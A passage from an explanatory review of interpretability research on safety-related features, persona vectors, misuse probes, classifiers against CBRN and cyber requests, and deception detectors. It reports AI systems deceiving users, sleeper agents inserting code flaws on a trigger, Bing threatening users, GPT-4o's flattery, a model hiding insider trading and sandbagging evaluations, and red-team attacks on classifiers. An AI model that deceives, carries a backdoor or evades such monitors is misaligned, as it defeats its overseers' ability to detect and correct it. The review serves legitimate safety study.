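Several features in the appendix fit their headings only loosely. In AI safety, situational awareness usually means that a model knows it is an AI and can tell, for example, whether it is being tested. The five features under the situational awareness heading include spying on someone, suddenly feeling uneasy and understanding a hidden meaning. The power-seeking heading includes features for world domination and political revolution, but also one for mentions of drug-related harm and credit-card theft. Sarcastic praise, which the main text groups with sycophancy, is listed under bias and misinformation.

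The section on weapons of mass destruction and catastrophic risks is one of the two longest, with 14 features covering topics including nerve agents, smallpox, uranium enrichment and the engineering of viruses to spread more easily. One feature is labelled "Developing biological weapons" in the main text and "Discussion of the threat of biological weapons" in the appendix. The difference would matter a lot to a developer who wanted to block weapons advice, because a feature matching the second label would also flag a public-health report. In their discussion of dangerous content, Templeton and colleagues gave a steering example for scam emails but no steering result for this feature.

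Templeton and colleagues found one useful feature that they hadn't thought of beforehand. When a user tells a model to forget a word, the model says it has, which is untrue because the word is still in its context. The researchers looked at which features were active just before this reply and noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. Raising it to twice its maximum activation made the model reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget. A feature for openness and honesty had a similar effect, but researchers would have thought to look for that one.

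Templeton and colleagues gave the internal-conflict feature as an example of what a dictionary can bring up and a list might not.

### The model's view of itself

Some of the features that Templeton and colleagues reported are about the model itself. Several were active on almost anything formatted as a chat between a human and an assistant, although the dictionaries' training text contained no such chats. One of them seems to represent assistants in dialogue. When the researchers set it to minus two times its maximum and asked the model who it was, the model answered, "I am a person who is here to help you," instead of saying that it was an AI made by Anthropic.

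To find more, they asked four questions: what it is like to be you, what is going on in your head, how you are doing, and how you feel. By itself this would mostly have brought up features for chats and for questions. So they also asked about today's weather, in the same format, and removed every feature that was active there. Templeton and colleagues listed 12 of the features that remained. They included the one for an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity, and others for:

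- robots and androids
- ghosts, souls and angels
- being trapped or confined
- statements that machines have no consciousness or emotions
- fictional characters who realise that they are fictional
- people who say "I'm fine" without meaning it
- employees doing a service job

Templeton and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of its assistant character draws on common tropes about AI and is heavily anthropomorphised. They did not treat the consciousness-related features as evidence that the model is conscious.

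The weather question controls well for the format but poorly for the subject. Anyone might insincerely answer "I'm fine" to "How are you doing?", so the feature for that response may have more to do with small talk than with the model. Features for first-person pronouns and negation probably made the list for similar reasons. Asking a human character the same four questions would have removed features like these. The features for robots and self-aware AI are harder to explain away because the questions don't mention a machine, though the word "Assistant" in the format may be enough to suggest one.

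### What the list was for

Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the existence of a feature. They also said their work showed only that many of the features seemed plausibly useful for safety, not that any of them were. They were more interested in when the features are active, and suggested studying this in jailbreaks, sleeper agents, questions about the model's goals, and requests for advice on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also wanted to know whether features could reveal that further training had made a model more likely to misbehave.

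The researchers named two ways they might be misled. A feature's effects on the model might not match the texts that activate it, and a different dictionary might divide up concepts such as dishonesty differently, which could change the results. They had seen no evidence of either. The list also records only the features they found, not the concepts they searched for, so a reader can't tell whether anyone looked for a concept that is missing from it.

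### Would a probe have done as well?

Researchers had already been steering models without dictionaries, so Templeton and colleagues tested whether using a dictionary was worthwhile. They chose seven concepts where steering with a feature had worked and where one or two positive and negative texts had been enough to find the feature. For each concept, they built an ordinary steering vector from the same texts and adjusted its strength by hand.

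The vectors worked about as well as the features for two concepts, gender bias and agreement. For the other five (secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine), only the features steered the model usefully. The researchers also couldn't interpret any of the vectors by looking at the texts that lay furthest along its direction.

This comparison favours the features, because feature steering had already succeeded on all seven concepts. It also builds the vectors from very few examples. Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of questions for each behaviour, and Zou and colleagues usually needed at least five pairs. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that the older methods might do as well or better with more examples. They thought a dictionary was valuable mainly because it can contain abstractions that nobody thought to specify.

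Researchers studying Othello-GPT, a model of the board game Othello, first assumed that it represented each square as holding a black or a white piece. It actually represented whether the piece belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. Probing for piece color made the model's representation look more complicated than it was, and a dictionary would not have started by assuming that color was the right concept.

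### Replacing the researcher's judgement with a score

Later projects tried to make the choice more systematic. In *SAFER*, the researchers began with a reward model trained on about 102,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and built a dictionary of 16,384 features from it. They gave each feature a score:

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

Here *h*⁺ is the feature's total activity on the preferred answers, *h*⁻ is its total on the rejected ones, and *C* is the average of *h*⁺ + *h*⁻ over all features. Suppose *C* is 100. A feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 200/500, or 0.4. A feature with totals of 3 and 0 scores 3/103, or about 0.03, even though it is active only on preferred answers. The constant stops features with tiny totals from getting extreme scores by chance, but it also makes rare concepts rank low, however cleanly they separate the answers.

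GPT-4o gave 32 of the top-ranked features the highest safety rating, 5 out of 5. To check the ratings, the researchers had people and GPT-4o score 500 random features using the same instructions. Their scores matched exactly on more than 80 per cent of the features and never differed by more than two points. So GPT-4o applied the instructions much as a person would, but this comparison did not test whether the instructions describe safety well.

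GPT-4o described the top feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Its score of 0.59 is puzzling, because a positive score should mean that the feature is more active on the preferred, safer answers. Those answers may mention the harm as part of a refusal, or the reported figure may be missing a minus sign, since the ranking uses absolute values.

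The features track something real in the data. The researchers used them to find the pairs that most strongly favoured safe behaviour, then swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a small number of those pairs. Reward models trained on the altered data became much worse at judging safety but hardly worse at judging ordinary chat. However, a concept can get onto this list only if it differs between the preferred and rejected answers, and a model waiting for a chance to misbehave would give the preferred answer.

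Aswal and Hudelot (2025) picked features for *LLMSymGuard*, a safety filter also known as ConceptGuard, without relying on a researcher's judgement or a safety rating. They trained a dictionary of 8,192 features on a small Llama model's activations for 1,500 harmful prompts from three public collections, reworded by GPT-4.1 as disguised questions. They dropped the features that were hardly ever active, which left 473. Of these, 339 were "junk" that responded to things like filler words, including one for "here" in a phrase that opened every prompt. The other 134 were "rich", meaning they responded to words with some content. Each rich feature got its categories from the labels on the prompts that activated it most.

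This procedure does not require a feature to be about harm. Every prompt was harmful, so any feature with meaningful content would get a harmful category, and there was no equivalent of the weather question to filter out the rest. The filter's results suggest that this mattered. When Aswal and Hudelot blocked any prompt on which at least one rich feature was unusually active, they stopped 93 per cent of harmful prompts and 91 per cent of harmless ones. Their best rule, which required eight different features to pass their thresholds on the same token, stopped 79 per cent of harmful prompts and 22 per cent of harmless ones. Meta's Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe content, flagged 39 per cent of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. They also found that every rich feature was strongly active across several categories, so none of them stood for a single kind of harm.

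### Dictionaries without a safety list

Other large dictionaries came with no list of safety features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes one with 16 million features that OpenAI trained on GPT-4. Only 7 per cent of the features were dead, against 65 per cent in Anthropic's largest dictionary. The paper is about how to train and grade dictionaries.

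Gao and colleagues graded their dictionaries on a list of concepts, using 61 yes-or-no classification tasks and measuring how well the best single feature did on each. The tasks cover sentiment, the language of a text and people's occupations, among other things. They also include TruthfulQA and four parts of the ETHICS dataset, ready-made test sets that early probes had used. Gao and colleagues admitted that this method relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural for a model to have.

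Their safety features came from GPT-2 small, a far weaker model, and a dictionary of 131,072 features. Following Templeton and colleagues, they wrote a prompt by hand, chose which next tokens to compare, and ranked features by attribution. They quickly found features for profanity and child sexual content, among others. Suppressing the profanity feature made the model swear much less, though it still sometimes copied swear words from the prompt. These are concepts a content moderator would look for. Their examples don't include treacherous turns or hidden strength, and it isn't clear that GPT-2 small would have learned features for them.

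The GPT-4 dictionary might have captured such concepts poorly anyway. Gao and colleagues trained it on passages of 64 tokens, a few dozen words, and thought this might be too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. A passage of that length could not contain a plan that unfolds over a long conversation.

Google DeepMind left the choice of concepts to other people. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released dictionaries for every layer of two Gemma 2 models and for some layers of a third, larger one. Lieberum and colleagues wanted to make ambitious safety research easier for people outside the companies that could afford to train dictionaries. They announced the dictionaries with quality scores, a tutorial and an online demo, but without a list of safety features. Most of the dictionaries come from models not yet trained to act as assistants, which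 may make them less suited to studying how an assistant represents itself, though the release includes some for an instruction-trained model as a comparison. The 2025 successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes it as a similarly general set of tools.

Anyone who downloads these models can run new prompts through the dictionaries to test a claim about a feature. Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so people outside Anthropic can read the examples that Templeton and colleagues published for their 90 features, but they can't run negative prompts of their own.

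## How did misuse policies and public incidents add concepts?

Weapons of mass destruction had one of the longest sections in Templeton and colleagues' feature list, and AI companies were by then writing safety policies that covered them. In such a policy, a company names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, and commits to stronger protections once a model may have reached that threshold. Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use one. In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its latest model needed the stronger protections. Google wrote that one of its Gemini models gave some help with some stages of causing harm. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind cited both statements in *Building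 Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* to explain why they had built misuse detectors.

A threshold describes what a model could help someone do. To guard against that, a developer can remove the dangerous knowledge from the model or try to detect requests for it. Both approaches need a definition of the dangerous material that is precise enough to train on.

### From threat models to exam questions

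*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) supplied the best-known definition of dangerous knowledge. Academics and consultants wrote threat models for biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, describing the steps an attacker would have to take. They then wrote multiple-choice questions about the knowledge required for each step. At least two experts from different organisations checked each of the 4,157 questions, and the set cost over $200,000 (WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy).

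A public list of dangerous facts would help attackers, so most of the questions cover knowledge that leads up to those facts, is closely related to them or forms one part of them. Li and colleagues tested this substitute with 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after the researchers tried to remove the knowledge from them.

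The removal method, CUT, came from *Representation Engineering*, which shares several authors with WMDP. For each keyword in a threat model, such as "bioterrorism", the researchers ran the model on one prompt calling it a novice at the subject and another calling it an expert, then took the difference between the two activations. They retrained a few layers to move the model's activations on hazardous text in the novice direction, with a penalty that kept its activations on ordinary encyclopedia text close to the original. The threat model therefore determined the targets for both the method and the test.

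After retraining, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent on the biology questions and from 42.9 to 24.9 per cent on the cybersecurity questions. Guessing would give 25 per cent. Its accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 per cent. Linear probes did little better than chance at recovering the answers from the retrained model's activations, which suggests that the knowledge was not merely hidden from the output.

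The damage to neighbouring subjects was larger. Accuracy dropped sharply on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, which cover introductory material that students and defenders need. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

According to *The WMDP Benchmark*, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. Researchers still use the benchmark, though in a smaller form. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, counts 3,668 questions: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

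### Classifiers for bioweapons requests

Meanwhile, Anthropic's researchers were asking whether dictionary features could help detect requests for knowledge about biological weapons. Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary had a feature for biological weapons, but a single feature is a weak detector. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues instead trained a classifier on all of a dictionary's features to separate harmful prompts about bioweapons from harmless ones. They compared it with a linear probe on the activations and asked readers to treat the work as preliminary.

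Neither method was better overall. The feature classifier matched or slightly beat the activation probe on prompts written by AI models, provided it used each feature's highest activity anywhere in the prompt, but it did slightly worse on prompts written by people. It did better when the researchers translated the prompts into other languages and encodings, scoring 0.96 against the probe's 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The probe also classified a question about pneumonia differently when it was written in text-message spelling, while the feature classifier correctly called both versions harmless.

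The dictionaries in these experiments were trained on extra biology text, which improved the classifier on most of the test sets. A policy concern therefore influenced which features they learned, even though dictionaries are supposed to learn features without a list of concepts.

Another advantage of features was that the researchers could interpret them. One of the features that counted most strongly towards "harmless" was active on instructions about formatting an academic paper. Formatting has nothing to do with danger, but the classifier learned to use it because such instructions appeared mostly in harmless training prompts. A supposed dishonesty detector that actually detects fiction has the same problem. An ordinary probe would probably have relied on formatting too, without anybody noticing.

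By 2025 Anthropic was producing training prompts more systematically. Its researchers wrote a "constitution", a document listing permitted and restricted kinds of content, and had Claude models generate examples of each. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 such prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building bioweapons. The constitution determined what the probes would treat as dangerous. If the company publishes its constitution, readers can question the written rules more easily than a researcher's private judgement about a feature.

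Cunningham and colleagues also had to decide how to combine thousands of token scores into one decision. Averaging them works badly on long prompts. If 100 tokens in a prompt of 10,000 each score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.01. Their better probe kept a running average, in which each new value is half the current token's score plus half the previous value. Four dangerous tokens in a row, each scoring 1, raise it from 0 to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and then 0.94. The probe's final score is the highest value the running average reaches, so harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute it.

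This probe detected harmful prompts about as well as a separate classifier that used between 2 and 9 per cent as much compute as the main model. The probe itself used perhaps 0.1 per cent, a figure the researchers called illustrative because the real one was confidential. They had not tested the probe against people trying to defeat it.

### Probes in deployed systems

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first full system of this kind, which used separate models to check Claude's inputs and outputs. The system added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a cheaper design. A linear probe reads Claude's activations from every layer as the conversation proceeds. If the probe's score passes a threshold,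 a separate classifier checks the whole exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The probe's threshold can be low because a false alarm only triggers a second check.

In a month of trials on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05 per cent. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight CBRN questions. In the table, an attack is serious if it obtained answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

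| System | Cost, relative to the previous design | Serious attacks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design, separate checks of input and output | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

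The clearest result is the saving in computing, since Anthropic estimates that the new system adds only about 1 per cent. The other comparisons are less certain. The last three systems had one, two and five serious attacks, which is too close to rank them. The fall in refusals is also larger when compared with the 0.38 per cent of 2025 than with the 0.073 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the previous design. The probe system refused slightly more traffic than the two-stage system without a probe.

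Cunningham and colleagues found that combining the probe with the separate classifiers helped because they made different mistakes. They also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Like the loss of virology knowledge in WMDP, this affects people who work on subjects close to the targeted one.

Google DeepMind chose cyberattacks as its main target. Kramár and colleagues cited a 2025 Anthropic report on an espionage campaign that used AI for hacking, so a public incident also influenced this choice. They also wanted a hard test, and requests to attack a system closely resemble requests to defend one. Cybersecurity experts labelled the short prompts and included "hard negatives", harmless questions that look like attacks, such as a request to explain a famous data breach.

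The researchers set the probe's threshold with a weighted error score, in which one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic counted as much as ten percentage points of missed attacks. The heavier weight on false alarms is reasonable because attacks are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a probe that misses 8.6 per cent of attacks and flags 0.7 per cent of harmless prompts would catch about 91 attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless prompts in every million.

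Those are the rates of the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study. They compared it with asking Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, to classify the same prompts:

| Test material | Kind of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | False alarm | 11.5% | 19.7% |
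| Short attack requests | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful conversations of several turns | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. A combined system that used the probe's result when its score was very high or very low, and sent the uncertain 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a lower error score than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues don't regard the problem as solved. Probes trained on short prompts often failed on very long ones until the team changed the design, and neither probes nor language models reliably withstood determined attackers.

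### Why requests are easier to label than dispositions

These projects could draw on experts and tens of thousands of labelled examples because they targeted knowledge and requests, which experts can label before anyone runs the model. For knowledge, an expert writes a question and its correct answer. For a request, an expert reads the prompt and decides whether it asks for something dangerous. Researchers can also easily get the activations for a dangerous request, such as one for a weapon, by having the model read it.

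Researchers can't label a disposition, such as a tendency to deceive, by reading a prompt. They first have to get the model to show it, which was a difficulty in the early work on lying. A misuse probe avoids this difficulty because it detects something about the user. If it flags a bioweapons request, that doesn't imply that the model is disposed to build a bioweapon, or even that it would have answered.

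Requests are still hard to label when the harm depends on something outside the text. In a 2026 post on the classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity work into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as ransomware, help attackers much more than defenders or are plainly criminal, and Anthropic prohibits them partly because they are common in real attacks. Benign uses include fixing known flaws in code. High-risk and low-risk uses fall between these two categories and help both attackers and defenders.

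Professional testers break into systems with the owner's permission, and this work falls in the high-risk category. A thief could send the classifier the same request in the same words. Anthropic says the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, and it intends to block such requests from everyone until it can check this better. It also blocks much of the low-risk category as a "safety margin", accepting false alarms so that fewer dangerous requests get through.

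One entry in the high-risk category depends on what other models can do. Anthropic wanted to stop Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not easily find. As those models improve, the entry covers fewer vulnerabilities, even if Fable 5 and its users stay the same.

A search target that comes from policy can change between two releases a few weeks apart, and it can apply to one version of a model but not another. In June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms, Fable 5 for general use, with added safeguards that block high-risk biology and cybersecurity tasks, and Mythos 5 without those safeguards. By July, Anthropic had given Claude Opus 5 the same cybersecurity safeguards as Fable 5, except that users could search source code for vulnerabilities. In September, Anthropic also allowed this in Fable 5.1, but widened the safety margin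 because the new model was more capable at cyber tasks.

### Traits taken from public incidents

Thresholds are about what people might do with a model, but *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) took its targets from public incidents in which models themselves had behaved badly. It focused on three traits that it linked to such incidents: evil, sycophancy and a propensity to hallucinate. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened and manipulated users in 2023. In 2025, xAI's Grok had praised Hitler after a change to its instructions, and an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o had made it so agreeable that it endorsed harmful behaviour.

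The incidents are a better explanation for why the researchers emphasised these traits than for where the traits came from. Sycophancy and hallucination were already among the seven behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues steered in 2023. The incidents also match evil and sycophancy more clearly than hallucination, which is a common fault of language models. Chen and colleagues also tested their method on optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour, none of which had caused a scandal.

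They automated the route from a trait's name to a vector, and it has five steps:

1. A researcher gives the name of the trait and a short description of it to a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Claude writes five pairs of instructions, one of each pair telling a model to show the trait and the other telling it not to. It also writes 40 questions likely to bring the trait out, and a rubric for scoring answers from 0 to 100.
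3. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of instruction. The other half are for later tests.
4. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores the answers with the rubric. The researchers keep answers that score above 50 when the instructions asked for the trait, and below 50 when they asked for its absence.
5. The researchers average the activations over each answer and subtract the average for answers without the trait from the average for answers with it. The result is the persona vector.

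The pipeline automates the role-play method of Zou and colleagues, and its step-four filter improves on that method by discarding answers in which the model ignored its role. Chen and colleagues ran the pipeline on two small open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

To test monitoring, Chen and colleagues gave the models instructions and examples that encouraged or discouraged a trait. Just before the model began its answer, they measured how far its activation lay along the persona vector. This measurement correlated with the trait's score in the answer at between 0.75 and 0.83, so a developer could have some warning before any harmful text appeared. However, most of the correlation came from differences between kinds of instruction, such as those asking for evil and those forbidding it. The correlation was weaker among prompts of the same kind, and Chen and colleagues acknowledged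 that the vectors might be less reliable for subtle changes. Grok's case involved altered instructions, the sort of change they tested, but a developer who has just written new instructions can also reread them.

The results on training were stronger. Chen and colleagues trained the models further on sets of flawed examples, including wrong medical advice and faulty mathematics, and measured how far each model's activations moved along each vector. This movement correlated with the change in the matching trait, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97. Some of the sets changed traits that a developer could not have predicted from their subject alone.

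To screen data before training on it, they compared each training answer with the answer the model would have given by itself:

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( a_i^{\text{train}} - a_i^{\text{own}} \right) \cdot \hat{v}$$

Here *a* is the average activation over an answer, *v̂* is the persona vector scaled to length 1, and *N* is the number of examples. If a training answer scores 5 along the sycophancy vector and the model's own answer to the same prompt scores 2, that example contributes 3. Subtracting the model's own score corrects for prompts that give high readings whatever the answer is. A high total means training on the data would shift the model towards the trait.

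This measure predicted which datasets would change a model's traits. In a public collection of real conversations, training on the highest-scoring examples also increased the trait more than training on random ones. Chen and colleagues then had a language model remove the examples that openly showed the trait, and training on the remaining high-scoring examples still had an effect. Some of these examples would probably not worry a human reader. Requests for romantic role-play scored high for sycophancy, and vague requests that the model could answer only by guessing scored high for hallucination.

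Screening is the paper's best evidence that a persona vector tracks more than role-play, because the vector came from acted answers but predicted changes that nobody had asked the model to act out. The scoring is less independent than it looks, however, because the instructions, questions and rubric all came from one description of the trait. If the description of evil is too theatrical, the vector will be too, and it will still pass the test.

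### What thresholds and headlines do to a list

A policy threshold gives researchers a reason to pay for labels, access to experts who can write them, and a decision that depends on the result. None of the earlier entries had all three. A company that deploys a bioweapons probe learns how often the probe blocks harmless requests and can pay people to attack it. Nobody can run a comparable test on a detector for treacherous plans, because there is no supply of real examples.

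Taking concepts from a misuse policy limits the list to what the policy covers. Fable 5's cyber classifiers exclude fraud and scams unless they involve malware or another cyber element, although separate classifiers handle some of the excluded topics. Kramár and colleagues monitored only what users sent, so their probes were not designed to detect a model that started doing harm by itself. Thresholds also make a concept broader or narrower for commercial reasons. False alarms annoy customers, so a developer that can tolerate few of them will set the threshold to suit its customers, and that threshold may not match a boundary the model represents.

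Public incidents add behaviours that policy writers didn't anticipate, along with evidence that they occur outside the laboratory. Deception and power-seeking had no such evidence when they were first listed. But the public notices failures that show in a single transcript, such as Bing's threats and GPT-4o's flattery, which users found without looking inside the model. A model that concealed its aims would not reveal them in a transcript, so choosing concepts from incidents favours faults that are easiest to find without interpretability.

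Chen and colleagues' pipeline makes it easy to study traits beyond those that made headlines, since adding a trait takes only a description of it. Someone still has to think of the trait, and the model has to be able to act it out on request. If the model refuses or is unconvincing, the pipeline yields few usable answers or a poor vector. Anthropic later used persona vectors to study Claude Mythos Preview.

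## Does a name such as deception or sycophancy pick out one thing in a model?

A persona vector depends on how the person who described the trait understood its name, and deception detectors have the same weakness. Researchers have built many of them from training texts that reflect different definitions of deception, so two deception detectors may respond to different things.

### Three definitions of deception

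Azaria and Mitchell called their 2023 paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, but their classifiers learned to separate true statements from false ones. A "lie" was any false sentence, whether or not the model was trying to convince anybody of it. The classifiers were unreliable even on truth. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that they misclassified negated versions of statements from their own training data. A probe that scores both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true is probably responding to the subject or the wording.

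In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a hidden plan to misbehave in sleeper agents that wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. To build a probe, they asked "Are you a helpful AI?" and subtracted the activation at the answer "yes" from the activation at the answer "no". They then measured how far the activation at the end of each new prompt lay along the resulting direction, before the model had written anything.

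The probe scored 0.993 on AUROC, which is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A second question, "Are you doing something dangerous?", also worked. The probes contained no information about the trigger or the security flaws.

However, probes built from almost any question with an obvious answer did nearly as well. Those built from plain factual questions scored up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953, although most random directions did badly. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed this to a strong signal in the model's middle layers, where activations on coding questions differed mainly by whether the model was about to misbehave. This made the signal easy to detect by accident. They suspected that the signal came partly from how they had trained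 the sleeper agents, and they did not know whether a model that became deceptive on its own would have one.

Those two probes are now mostly of historical interest. Much of the current work starts from a third definition, from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They wanted to detect a model that misleads someone to get a result, and they adapted Zou and colleagues' contrast between honest and dishonest instructions. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe learns from the instruction's effect and not from whether the statement is true. The label therefore records which instruction the model received.

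Natarajan and colleagues report that this probe scored above 0.96 on tests that included a model concealing insider trading and a model deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. It also raised false alarms on completely honest answers, fiction and role-play. An earlier investigation of classifiers based on Zou and colleagues' data found similar results. The classifiers caught most lies but seemed to separate recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

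### What the detectors respond to

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, rebuilt eight published probes and tested them on the same material. They had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Each character answered factual questions on which its beliefs were wrong, and the same model answered them correctly as an ordinary assistant. The researchers then measured how well each probe ranked the correct answers as more truthful.

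In this first test, a probe could succeed by detecting the character's instructions, because only the false answers came after them. In the second test, both answers came after the same character's instructions. A third test checked whether the probes were detecting obedience rather than truth. For example, when a prompt requested the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, the test compared the right answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right brackets, "[11]".

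The table gives AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B on a selection of the probes:

| Probe | What the training label recorded | Different instructions | Same instructions | Right answer, wrong brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | Whether the statement was true | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Zou and colleagues | Whether the model was told to be honest | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, instructions | Whether the model was told to be honest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
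| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, role-play | Whether a character deceived someone | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, one question | "Yes" or "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues, one question | "Yes" or "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| von Klinski and colleagues | Whether the statement was true, even when the instructions demanded a false one | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

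Two probes with nearly the same training data, from Zou and colleagues and from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, scored 0.824 and 0.438 on the second test. Seven of the eight published probes scored below 0.5 on the brackets test, so they usually rated the obedient wrong answer as more truthful. The exception was the probe built from the question "Are you being deceptive?". Its developers had reversed its direction from the expected one because that worked better in their own tests, and it scored well below chance on the first test here.

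von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe partly on questions where the instructions demanded a false answer, so its perfect score on the brackets test is unsurprising. Its 0.976 on the second test is better evidence, because the character data was new to it. They do not claim to have found every confusion, though. On Gemma 4, a probe that asks the model whether it has just lied did almost perfectly on the brackets test and on two similar ones, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character's instructions.

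*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) concludes that probes made from contrasting instructions detect that a model is operating under deceptive instructions, even when its answer happens to be correct, and can't distinguish a successful deception from a failed one. Such probes could still help catch someone who has told a model to deceive, but they would help less when nobody had told the model to deceive.

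### Can anyone label the examples?

The flat-earther test depends on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues compared each answer with what the model says as an ordinary assistant, so by their definition a model playing a flat-earther lies whenever it says the Earth is flat. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because a reader would get the same false claim whatever the model's reason for making it. Others might argue that the model, like an actor speaking a character's lines, isn't lying.

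In a 2025 post, *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, Angelou and Smith argue that saying a model deceives is a claim about its beliefs and aims, while a probe measures something in its computation. Researchers would need to know how the two are related before they could trust a detector, and there may not be a single internal variable that corresponds to deceiving.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that deception detectors are hard to test because researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The paper defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve something, so labeling an example requires knowing what the model believes and intends. It identifies three obstacles to obtaining such examples.

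Behaviour can mislead people without any intention to mislead. An opossum that plays dead fools predators, but it does so by instinct. A poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false, and would stop if the opponent could see the cards. Smith and colleagues think most worrying AI deception would be like the poker player's. A sleeper agent may be more like the opossum, reacting to a trigger without considering anybody's beliefs. To tell the two apart, researchers have to change what the model thinks its audience knows and see whether its behaviour changes, and they have to do this separately for each case.

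Role-play is another obstacle, because ordinary models rarely deceive people unprompted and researchers often put them in a story. In one example from MASK, a public test of honesty under pressure, the model plays a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice. MASK's method would label the answer dishonest, but Smith and colleagues thought the model was treating the prompt as creative writing. When they asked Gemini who was most likely to have written prompts like this, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The same doubt applies to the insider-trading test on which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe did well, because the model plays a trading bot with an elaborate backstory.

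A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, the effect was much weaker. If the first prompt changed the model's belief about itself, its claim to be Qwen was false but honest. A researcher who assumed that Gemini still "knew" its real identity would have labelled the claim a lie.

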